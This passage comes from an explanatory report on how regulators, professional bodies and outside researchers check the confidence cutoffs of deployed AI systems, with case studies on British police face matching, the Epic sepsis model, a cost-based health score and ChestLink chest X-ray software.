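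| EU AI Act, from 2027–28 | The provider, with help from the user | Accuracy measures and "probabilistic thresholds" | Only public authorities | Correction, withdrawal, fines |
| British device rules | The manufacturer | None | No, but public hospitals must answer information requests | Correction, withdrawal from sale |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms | Accuracy and error rate of automated moderation | Yes, the platform's auditor and approved researchers | Recommendations, fines |

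### American device law

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their medical devices. These reports are better for detecting a broken pump than a cutoff that misses too many cases. If software with a promised miss rate of 1% overlooks a patient's cancer, the report of that one case can't show whether the rate is still 1% or has risen to 3%.

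The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market, under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the market-oriented American think tank Paragon Health Institute, the agency has described this authority as limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such studies much.

The FDA addressed cutoffs most directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which calls them operating points. It recommends that the labelling describe performance at each operating point, with results for subgroups where applicable. The subgroups can include types of equipment as well as patients, so a clinic with Philips mammography machines might learn before buying an AI device that a cutoff works poorly on images from those machines. If a hospital can change the operating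 point, the labelling should explain when to do so and how users can tell which one is active. The labelling section's examples of performance measures include AUROC, sensitivity and predictive values, but not calibration.

According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft also recommends that manufacturers have a strategy for detecting and addressing changes in performance. Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Development of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reported that the agency asked for comments on using a monitoring plan to reduce risk. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation" and its recommendations are non-binding, so manufacturers are not required to follow it.

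*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* covered 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023 and found that 9.0% of them, about 62, "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". Researchers often cite this figure as the share of FDA-authorised AI devices that have a surveillance plan, but a manufacturer can track performance without running a prospective study. The review also looked at what manufacturers reported, so it would miss any monitoring a company did privately. The figure does not show how many of the 62 studies went ahead or whether any of them measured calibration.

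HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a newer study of 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found that only three had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. Because these figures measure something different from the earlier count, they do not show whether the share has changed.

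In September 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* asked hospitals and companies how they measure performance in live use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they divide the work between experts and automated monitors. It discussed drift but did not mention calibration or cutoffs, and it created no duties. The American Hospital Association replied that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The association also asked the FDA not to extend new requirements to decision-support software that the law does not treat as a medical device.

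That exception now matters more for risk scores. In 2022 the FDA said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease generally counted as a device, but its January 2026 guidance on decision support relaxed that position. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A heart-risk score that a doctor can trace back to age and blood pressure may therefore fall outside FDA oversight, including any monitoring. The exception does not cover software that analyses medical images. Software that clears patients without a clinician would have trouble qualifying, because it replaces the clinician's judgement.

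When a device fails, it is usually recalled, which for software often means a correction rather than removal from the market. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. The other 890 devices may have had no recalls because they worked well or because nobody checked the patients they cleared.

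### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that take open-ended input and can produce different answers to the same question. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later.

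The FDA says the range of possible inputs and outputs for a generative AI device may be too large to test a representative sample, which could make ordinary testing impractical (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). It is therefore considering an approach modelled on how the medical profession assesses doctors. A device would first take a set of standard tests, or benchmarks, and its maker would then confirm the results on real cases or in a clinical study.

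Calibration and uncertainty is one of the ten areas proposed for these benchmarks. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a device that shows false confidence about contested or outdated information would fail on safety. Such a test measures how sure an answer sounds, so a device could pass it and still estimate a 5% risk for patients whose actual risk is 10%.

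For monitoring after release, the paper suggests these options:

- The manufacturer periodically repeats the benchmarks and compares the results with the thresholds set before release.
- Independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- Someone monitors the device for drift or declining performance.

Repeating the benchmarks would show whether an update had changed the device, but not whether the hospital's patients had changed. A clinician's review could show either, if the sample included cases the device had cleared. The FDA also asks who should do this work. Arnold & Porter list manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional societies among the candidates, and report that the agency is considering a role for qualified third parties in benchmarking and in judging answers. According to Innolitics, these judges, including any that are language models, would have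 to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

The FDA's most disputed question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, has argued for this since 2024. It points out that a pre-release study tests one version on one population, months before launch, whereas monitoring continues and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The change would also save manufacturers money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical that the agency will do this. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

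The trade also moves some of the risk to patients, because monitoring takes time. Suppose clinicians review 200 random answers a month and the rate of serious errors doubles from 1% to 2%. Over three months they would expect to find 12 errors instead of 6. If they raise an alarm at 11 errors, they have about a 65% chance of detecting the change in that time, and would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate had stayed at 1%. Over the same three months, a device that handles 10,000 cases a month would make about 300 additional serious errors.

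Many generative devices rely on a model from another company, and that company can change the model without involving the device maker. The paper suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer would describe the model confidentially to the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker could refer to the file in its application, but an outside auditor could not see it.

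### The European Union

The EU requires medical device manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each product throughout its lifetime. For most diagnostic software, a notified body inspects the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It can suspend or withdraw the device's certificate, and national authorities can order the product off the market. However, the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The inspectors see the manufacturer's complaints, test reports and procedures, but hospitals hold the diagnoses of patients the software cleared.

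The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Under the Act, the provider must monitor the system's performance after release and declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". That wording could cover the cutoff for human review, but it could equally mean a pass mark for the test. The Act does not require anyone to measure calibration.

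The organisation that uses the system must monitor how it works, tell the provider about risks, and keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. In breast screening, it can take two years to learn whether a woman who was cleared had cancer. A hospital that kept logs for only six months would have deleted her score before an auditor could compare it with the outcome.

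Public authorities can demand a system's technical documentation, its training and test data, and in some circumstances its source code. They can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and breaches of the main duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A patient can complain to an authority, but neither patients nor independent researchers have a general right to the logs.

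### Britain and the Royal College of Radiologists

Great Britain tightened its medical device rules in June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, analyse the data they collect, correct problems, and report serious incidents to the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices. The rules don't specify how to check a score or a cutoff. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, to recommend a new framework in 2026.

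The most detailed British advice is for hospitals, and it comes from the Royal College of Radiologists, a professional body that cannot enforce it. The college's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) tells departments to put a named person in charge of monitoring and to compare the software's results with pathology or patient outcomes where possible. Departments should also track how often the software and the radiologists disagree, and check performance on different scanners. If something goes wrong, the department itself should report it to the MHRA rather than leave this to the supplier.

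British law requires hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must list the company, product, current version and installation dates. It doesn't have to include the confidence cutoff, so two hospitals with identical entries could be clearing very different shares of their patients.

The college illustrates its advice with a sample audit for departments to follow, using invented figures. The audit covers software that detects a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. It begins with a silent run and continues after the software goes live. In the simple version, staff review every X-ray the software flagged and count how many flags were right, but they cannot find the cases it missed this way.

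The fuller version searches all the radiology reports for mentions of a pneumothorax and compares them with the software's results. An expert then settles the disagreements. This finds cases that the software missed and the radiologist reported, but if both missed a pneumothorax, the audit counts the case as a true negative. The method also requires a radiologist's report for every X-ray, so a hospital that lets software clear X-rays without a radiologist would have no reports to compare for the cases it most needs to check.

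The college suggests that a rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles might prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. Whether such a rise reflects a real change depends on the number of cases. With 100 cases in each cycle, an increase from three disagreements to eight could easily be due to chance, but with 500 cases, an increase from 15 to 40 almost certainly would not be.

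Unlike the device rules, the guidance addresses cutoffs directly. It warns that "default AI thresholds are not generalisable" and may need adjusting for each software version. Its example is the upgrade of mammography machines in north-east Scotland. The college presents this as something a clinical team noticed in live use, although the study used past mammograms. In another example, a department ran the old and new versions of a program that measures lung nodules on the same scans. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up.

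The college also provides questions to ask suppliers, including how they detect drift, whether they retest after updates, and how the software performs by age, sex and ethnicity. A hospital has the most leverage to get answers before it signs the contract. Outsiders such as journalists and researchers have less leverage, but they can ask for an audit report through a freedom of information request. NHS hospitals must answer these requests, though they can withhold personal data and some commercial information.

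### Accreditation, registries and assurance laboratories

Several voluntary schemes cover some of what the law leaves out. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, published joint guidance that recommends monitoring AI tools after release. Such accreditation can confirm that a hospital has a monitoring procedure and someone responsible for it, but it does not involve retesting the cutoff on the hospital's patients.

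Registries pool information from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology runs one that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists lists which departments use which products, so a hospital with a problem can find others using the same tool. Paragon Health Institute proposes a registry in which hospitals would share only summary figures on errors and outcomes. The registry would alert the manufacturer, the FDA and the other hospitals.

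Pooling helps most with small groups. In the earlier example, 50 clean reviews from one ethnic group ruled out only a rate above about 5.8%. If 40 hospitals each review 50 such cases and find no positives, together they can rule out a rate above 0.15%. But an average over 40 hospitals can hide one hospital whose new scanner has made the scores too low, so the registry has to show results by site as well.

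Paragon's proposal also includes periodic retesting on the manufacturer's original test data, often at first and then less often if the results remain stable. This takes little work because the cases already have labels, but like repeated benchmarks, it misses changes in the patients. The proposal reserves its extra monitoring for devices whose outputs can vary for the same input. The AI system in the Scottish mammography study had not changed when its recall rate jumped, so a product like it could fall outside the scheme.

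Assurance laboratories would test products independently, using their own patient data. If they tested every mammography product on the same cases, hospitals could compare miss rates directly, which they can't do when each manufacturer chooses its own test population.

### Online platforms and American state laws

The Digital Services Act is the only regime in the table that requires an audit by an independent firm and also lets researchers apply for data. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to their data and premises. An auditor can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish the report. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations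 or explain why it won't. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

Platforms must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest ones must do so for each EU language. The auditors check whether a platform has met each of its duties under the Act. Because the Act sets no maximum error rate, a platform can receive a positive conclusion on this duty even if its moderation is inaccurate, as long as it reports its figures properly.

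A platform's reported error rate can depend heavily on the measure it chooses. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts and clears 990,000, and users successfully appeal against 200 of the removals. The platform could report an error rate of 2%. If 5,000 of the cleared posts also broke the rules, and all the other removals were right, the software missed 5,000 of 14,800 forbidden posts, or 34%. An auditor would have to review a random sample of cleared posts to find this out. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data from these platforms to study certain risks to society.

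Two American state laws on AI took effect in January 2026, but neither requires anyone to audit a deployed confidence cutoff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, and requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, so a hiring cutoff with a discriminatory effect could breach it.

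New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. An employer's cutoff for interviews may be much higher. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the auditor finds no difference, even if 10% of the men and only 4% of the women score high enough for an interview.

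### The dispute over outside audits

The main argument for outside audits is that developers and hospitals both have reasons not to look for missed cases. The main objections are that audits cost too much, go out of date and reveal little about any individual patient. Coleman (2026), who works at the Paragon Health Institute and writes about medical imaging, makes all three objections to third-party certification in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

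A certifier would need images from many kinds of patients and machines, and specialists to label them. Coleman expects the expense to widen the gap between rich hospitals and rural ones. A certificate also describes the product on one date, so an update can make it obsolete. Even a well-tested product may fail for a patient whose images differ from those in the test. Coleman argues that a demographically diverse test set does not solve this problem, because a patient can belong to a well-represented group and still have an unusual image.

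Coleman instead proposes a voluntary check on each patient, which he calls Digital Similarity Analysis. Before the AI system reads an image, separate software compares it with the developer's training and test images. The software combines several measures into one score, including the image's similarity to each collection as a whole and to the nearest test image. Test images get more weight than training images because they show where the developer has checked the system's performance. If the patient's image is too different, the doctor gets a warning and can decide not to use the system, ask for a second check, or trust the result less. The developer's images stay confidential, and Coleman expects the cost to be low because many hospitals could share the software.

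Such a check could have helped with the Philips mammograms in Switzerland if they looked different enough from the developer's images. It would warn a doctor about the individual patient she is seeing, which a certificate cannot do. It also needs no labels in daily use, so a hospital could run it on every cleared case.

But the similarity score needs its own cutoff, and Coleman acknowledges that someone still has to test where to put it. He also notes that an unusual image does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. To find out whether the system makes more mistakes on unusual images, researchers would need labelled results from real patients, the costly data he hopes to avoid. When he compares the options, he describes their costs as low or high without giving amounts.

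The check would also miss errors on images that look familiar, such as the scans with very faint bleeds that every model in the Stanford study missed. Like other methods that use no labels, it could not detect a change in risk among patients whose images looked the same as before. A hospital could use the check to decide which patients need extra care, but the hospital would still need outcomes to calculate a miss rate. Coleman acknowledges that certification could be combined with monitoring after release, and that his check could work alongside other safety measures.

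Cost is a stronger objection. If each reading cost £10, an invented figure, the random review of about 24,000 cleared cases in the earlier example would cost a hospital £240,000 a year for one product. If 40 similar hospitals shared the review, each would read 600 cases and pay £6,000 a year, but the result would apply only to the group, not to individual hospitals.

Notified bodies and the auditors of online platforms are both paid by the companies they check, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes only the most obvious incentive. A regulator could instead collect a levy from all manufacturers and assign the auditors itself. Companies could then no longer replace an auditor who found too many missed cases.

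## What outside checks of live cutoffs have found

Few outside checks of deployed cutoffs have been published. The best-documented case is the face-matching software used by British police, which a laboratory, an inspectorate and journalists have all examined. Researchers have also checked two risk scores used in American hospitals and a chest X-ray product in Birmingham.

### Face matching in the Police National Database

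British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Software from Cognitec scores how similar each photograph is to the picture and returns a list of candidates, best match first. Only photographs that score above a cutoff can appear on the list, so if none does, the officer has no candidates to review.

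The police miss a suspect who is in the database but scores below the cutoff. If the suspect is not in the database but somebody else scores above the cutoff, that person becomes a candidate in a criminal investigation and may never find out.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software. The testers could run searches and see the scores, but they used a prepared set of labelled photographs rather than searches that police had made. According to the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the set showed 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, which included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The database contained a photograph of the person in 3,513 searches and did not in the other 3,914.

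With no cutoff, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table gives the results with a cutoff. The second column covers people in the database, and the others cover people not in it.

| Cutoff | Right person returned | Wrong person returned: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
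| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a cutoff of 0.80, the difference between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Asian and Black people could be. The exact rates are less certain. The white rate is 0.04% and its standard error is also 0.04%, so the rate probably comes from a single wrong match. The set included only 60 Black women, and their true rate at this cutoff could be from about 5% to 15%.

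The cutoff and the choice of measure both affect how unequal the software looks. At 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white woman (9.9% against 0.1%). At 0.70, it was less than five times as likely (71.6% against 14.9%), but the gap between the two groups was 57 percentage points, up from 10. Someone who looked only at the ratio could conclude that the lower cutoff was fairer.

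The strict cutoff also produced a racial disparity. At 0.90, the software returned no wrong people, but it found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people.

The laboratory also estimated the results if the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a cutoff of 0.70. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those wrong candidates. The real database doesn't hold equal numbers of each group, so the shares in live use would be different.

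### Raising the cutoff and lowering it again

These findings led the police to raise the cutoff, but only briefly. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, describes internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across forces. The council ordered a cutoff high enough to reduce the bias significantly, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old cutoff.

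Published accounts differ on when the council reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the council reversed the change "the following month", which could mean October. The police inspectorate later dated both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. These accounts can both be right if the council ordered the change in October, notified chief constables in early November and reversed it later that month. November is the better-supported date for the reversal because an official inspection names that month. Either way, the higher cutoff applied for weeks at most, so the 14% figure covers only a short period.

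The change would have removed all candidates from about 10,500 of the 25,000 searches run each month. The dispute depends on how many of those searches had listed the right person. The forces counted a search as producing a possible match even if nobody on its list was the right person.

If the higher cutoff was 0.90 and the software performed as well on the police's pictures as on the laboratory's, it still found 92% of the people who were in the database. In that case, only about 15% of searches would have been for someone in the database, and most of the lists that disappeared would have contained only strangers. Raising the cutoff would have lost the police few correct matches. But the laboratory's pictures were mostly of good quality, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality. A blurred CCTV image of the right person might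 score far below 0.90, and the higher cutoff would then have made the police miss real suspects.

The police could have settled this by randomly sampling the searches that no longer returned candidates and following up their old candidate lists. The published accounts describe no such check. Figures from Scotland suggest that few lists produce a lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) covers 3,813 searches of the same database in 2023–24, before the cutoff changed, which produced 57 leads, or 1.5%. The comparison is rough because a lead is defined more narrowly than a possible match, and Scottish officers may submit different pictures.

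Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database at the council, defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz, saying it "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. That is a reasonable argument for accepting some wrong candidates to find more suspects. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how many more suspects and wrong candidates the lower cutoff produces. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face matching, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

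The police and the Home Office have also refused to say what the cutoff is now. The Home Office says only that the right person appears in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting used by police", if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database, and at 0.75 in almost four in ten, although the Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The live rates at the same cutoff are probably higher, because the real database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's and so is more likely to contain someone who looks similar.

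Outsiders who might have intervened heard about the problem late. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women, according to Wilding and Boffey. The written parliamentary answer *Police* (Jones, 2026) says that the laboratory first shared findings with the Home Office in March 2024 and that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of it more than a year after ministers did. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, that the office had found out the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Another ministerial answer, *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025), correctly notes that the Home Office briefed the ICO before publishing the laboratory's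 report, but the briefing came only days ahead.

### The reply that people review every match

The Home Office and the police argue that the software's errors do not determine what happens to anyone. A trained operator reviews every possible match, and then an investigating officer does too. Officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and find other support for it before they act. After the laboratory's findings, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these rules.

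The laboratory did not test this safeguard, because its study covered only the software. Careful review would remove most of the errors but leave the inequality in place. In 10,000 searches for Black women and 10,000 for white women, all of women who are not in the database, the laboratory's rates at a cutoff of 0.75 imply wrong candidates in 3,850 searches for Black women and 320 for white women. If reviewers wrongly accept a candidate in 1 in 100 of the searches that return wrong candidates, they accept nearly 40 for Black women and about three for white women, which is still a ratio of 12 to 1.

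Reviewers may do worse than this because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the person in the picture, which makes the wrong candidates hard to reject.

In 2025 the home secretary asked HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to look into the matter. It visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published its findings in November, summarised in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. Less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action as a result, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

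A Home Office survey also gives reason to doubt the assurance that renewed training protects people from the bias. Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds of the 779 database users surveyed could not remember any training on facial recognition in the past year. Roughly a third of officers either wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users answered the survey, so they may not be typical.

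Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face-matching records, which could show how often officers skip a step. The police chiefs' own figures, reported by LBC, are as follows:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

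Only 12 of the 43 forces showed that they had done the audit. The requirement to check 1% of searches is also too low for small forces. Some make fewer than 1,000 searches a year, so they would check at most ten records. Even if all ten were in order, up to a quarter of the force's other searches could still have problems.

The inspectorate's findings therefore contradict the strong version of the reply, that review and corroboration reliably protect everyone the software wrongly selects. The published findings describe cases and gaps in training but give no rate of wrong matches that got past both reviewers, so they do not show how often the safeguards fail.

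No one knows how many people the bias has harmed, either. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee forces on the public's behalf, attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design (APCC (2025)). In January 2026, a member of parliament asked the Home Office whether it had estimated the number of misidentifications. Jones, the policing minister, gave no estimate and referred to the coming inspection. The inspectors later reported that they could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

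The campaign group Big Brother Watch points to wrongful arrests that followed face matching, including the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours. His case shows that review can fail, but an investigator would need the candidate's score, the cutoff on that day and the reviewers' notes to find out whether the cutoff was to blame. Big Brother Watch also says that forces are not recording how they use the technology. If so, older cases may be impossible to reconstruct.

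The ICO has audited five police forces since 2025, with their agreement. Its auditors read policies, interviewed staff and inspected records, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Greater Manchester Police received only "limited" assurance for matching against stored photographs, partly because it had no policy for using the national database. The forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part. These audits can improve the records that later checks will need, but they did not measure how often the software or its reviewers were wrong.

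The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia, and trials were under way in November 2026. The National Physical Laboratory also tested this software. At cutoffs between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, it found the right person every time and never returned a wrong one, in any group, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office says police can therefore use it at settings with no significant differences between groups.

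The old software also had such settings. At 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in wrong candidates, and the software still found 97.4% of the people in the database. The police dropped a stricter cutoff because of their results with their own pictures. Whether they keep a safe setting this time will depend on how the new software scores poor images, and the public will know only if the police publish the cutoff.

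### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chances of survival. Epic, an American company that makes hospital records software, supplies a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when the risk score reaches a cutoff. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a check of the model at the university's hospital. They were independent of Epic but not of the hospital. They did not need Epic's help because the hospital already had the scores and the patients' outcomes.

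The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The hospital's cutoff was 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. At that cutoff, the model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Doctors had already started treating many of the patients it caught. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

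A different cutoff would not have helped much. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis each follow a bell curve, which fits the results at the cutoff of 6, a cutoff that caught 80% of the sepsis patients would also trigger alerts for almost two-thirds of the patients without sepsis. The scores were also poorly calibrated, but recalibration could not have fixed how poorly they ranked patients by risk.

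Epic objected that the study did not account for the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. Local tuning can improve a model, and one hospital's result may not hold elsewhere. But Michigan had used a cutoff from the recommended range, and its patients were the kind the product was meant for.

In the first weeks of the pandemic, the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% across 24 American hospitals that used the model. COVID-19 can cause the same signs as sepsis, such as fever and fast breathing. Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts in April 2020. Staff could see this failure without labels because it produced extra alerts.

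A later Michigan study, which Fahad Kamran and colleagues published in 2024, looked at when the model's high scores appeared. The model's AUROC was 0.87 using scores from a patient's whole stay, 0.62 using only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance using only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The scores partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions. An auditor who ignored the timing would have found that the model ranked patients well and missed that it was of little use as a warning.

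Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. These changes address the main criticisms of the original. But hospitals that train the model locally end up with different models under the same name, so a good result for the new version at one hospital is only weak evidence of how it will perform at another.

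### A health score that predicted spending

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. At the hospital they studied, the extra-care programme automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The researchers had the scores, medical records, insurance claims and self-reported race of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

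Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, and white patients had 3.8. To estimate how this gap affected who was identified, the researchers repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patient above the cutoff with the sickest Black patient below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

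The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and by that standard it was well calibrated for both groups. But Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients and cost about $1,800 less a year, so cost was a poor substitute for need. If the developer had asked an auditor to check the score against spending, the score would have passed. The researchers found the problem because they had medical records and could check the score against a measure other than spending.

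They then trained models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. When the models predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Unlike in the police case, the cutoff stayed at the same percentile, and the improvement came from changing what the score predicted.

The hospital's doctors could override the score, much as police reviewers can reject a match. They enrolled somewhat more Black patients than the score alone would have, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

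The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tested a combined prediction of health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test does not show how many hospitals later changed the score they used.

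### ChestLink in Birmingham

The medical algorithmic audit, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a framework that hospitals can use with a developer's cooperation. It borrows a technique from engineering that lists the ways a system might fail and how serious each failure would be. The auditors work through these steps:

1. They define what the system is for and what the audit will cover.
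2. They map how patients and data move through the system, and list possible failures.
3. They collect the documents, data and earlier test results.
4. They test the system by examining its errors for patterns, comparing groups of patients and trying inputs that might make it fail.
5. They decide how to reduce the risks they found, and when to repeat the audit.

A check in Birmingham applied this framework to ChestLink, the software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and compared the software's results with 82,761 radiology reports. A comparison this large helps the error analysis because it can include enough misses to show patterns. If 40,000 of the X-rays were abnormal, for instance, a miss rate of 0.1% would give the auditors about 40 misses to study, compared with about one in a set of 1,000 abnormal X-rays.

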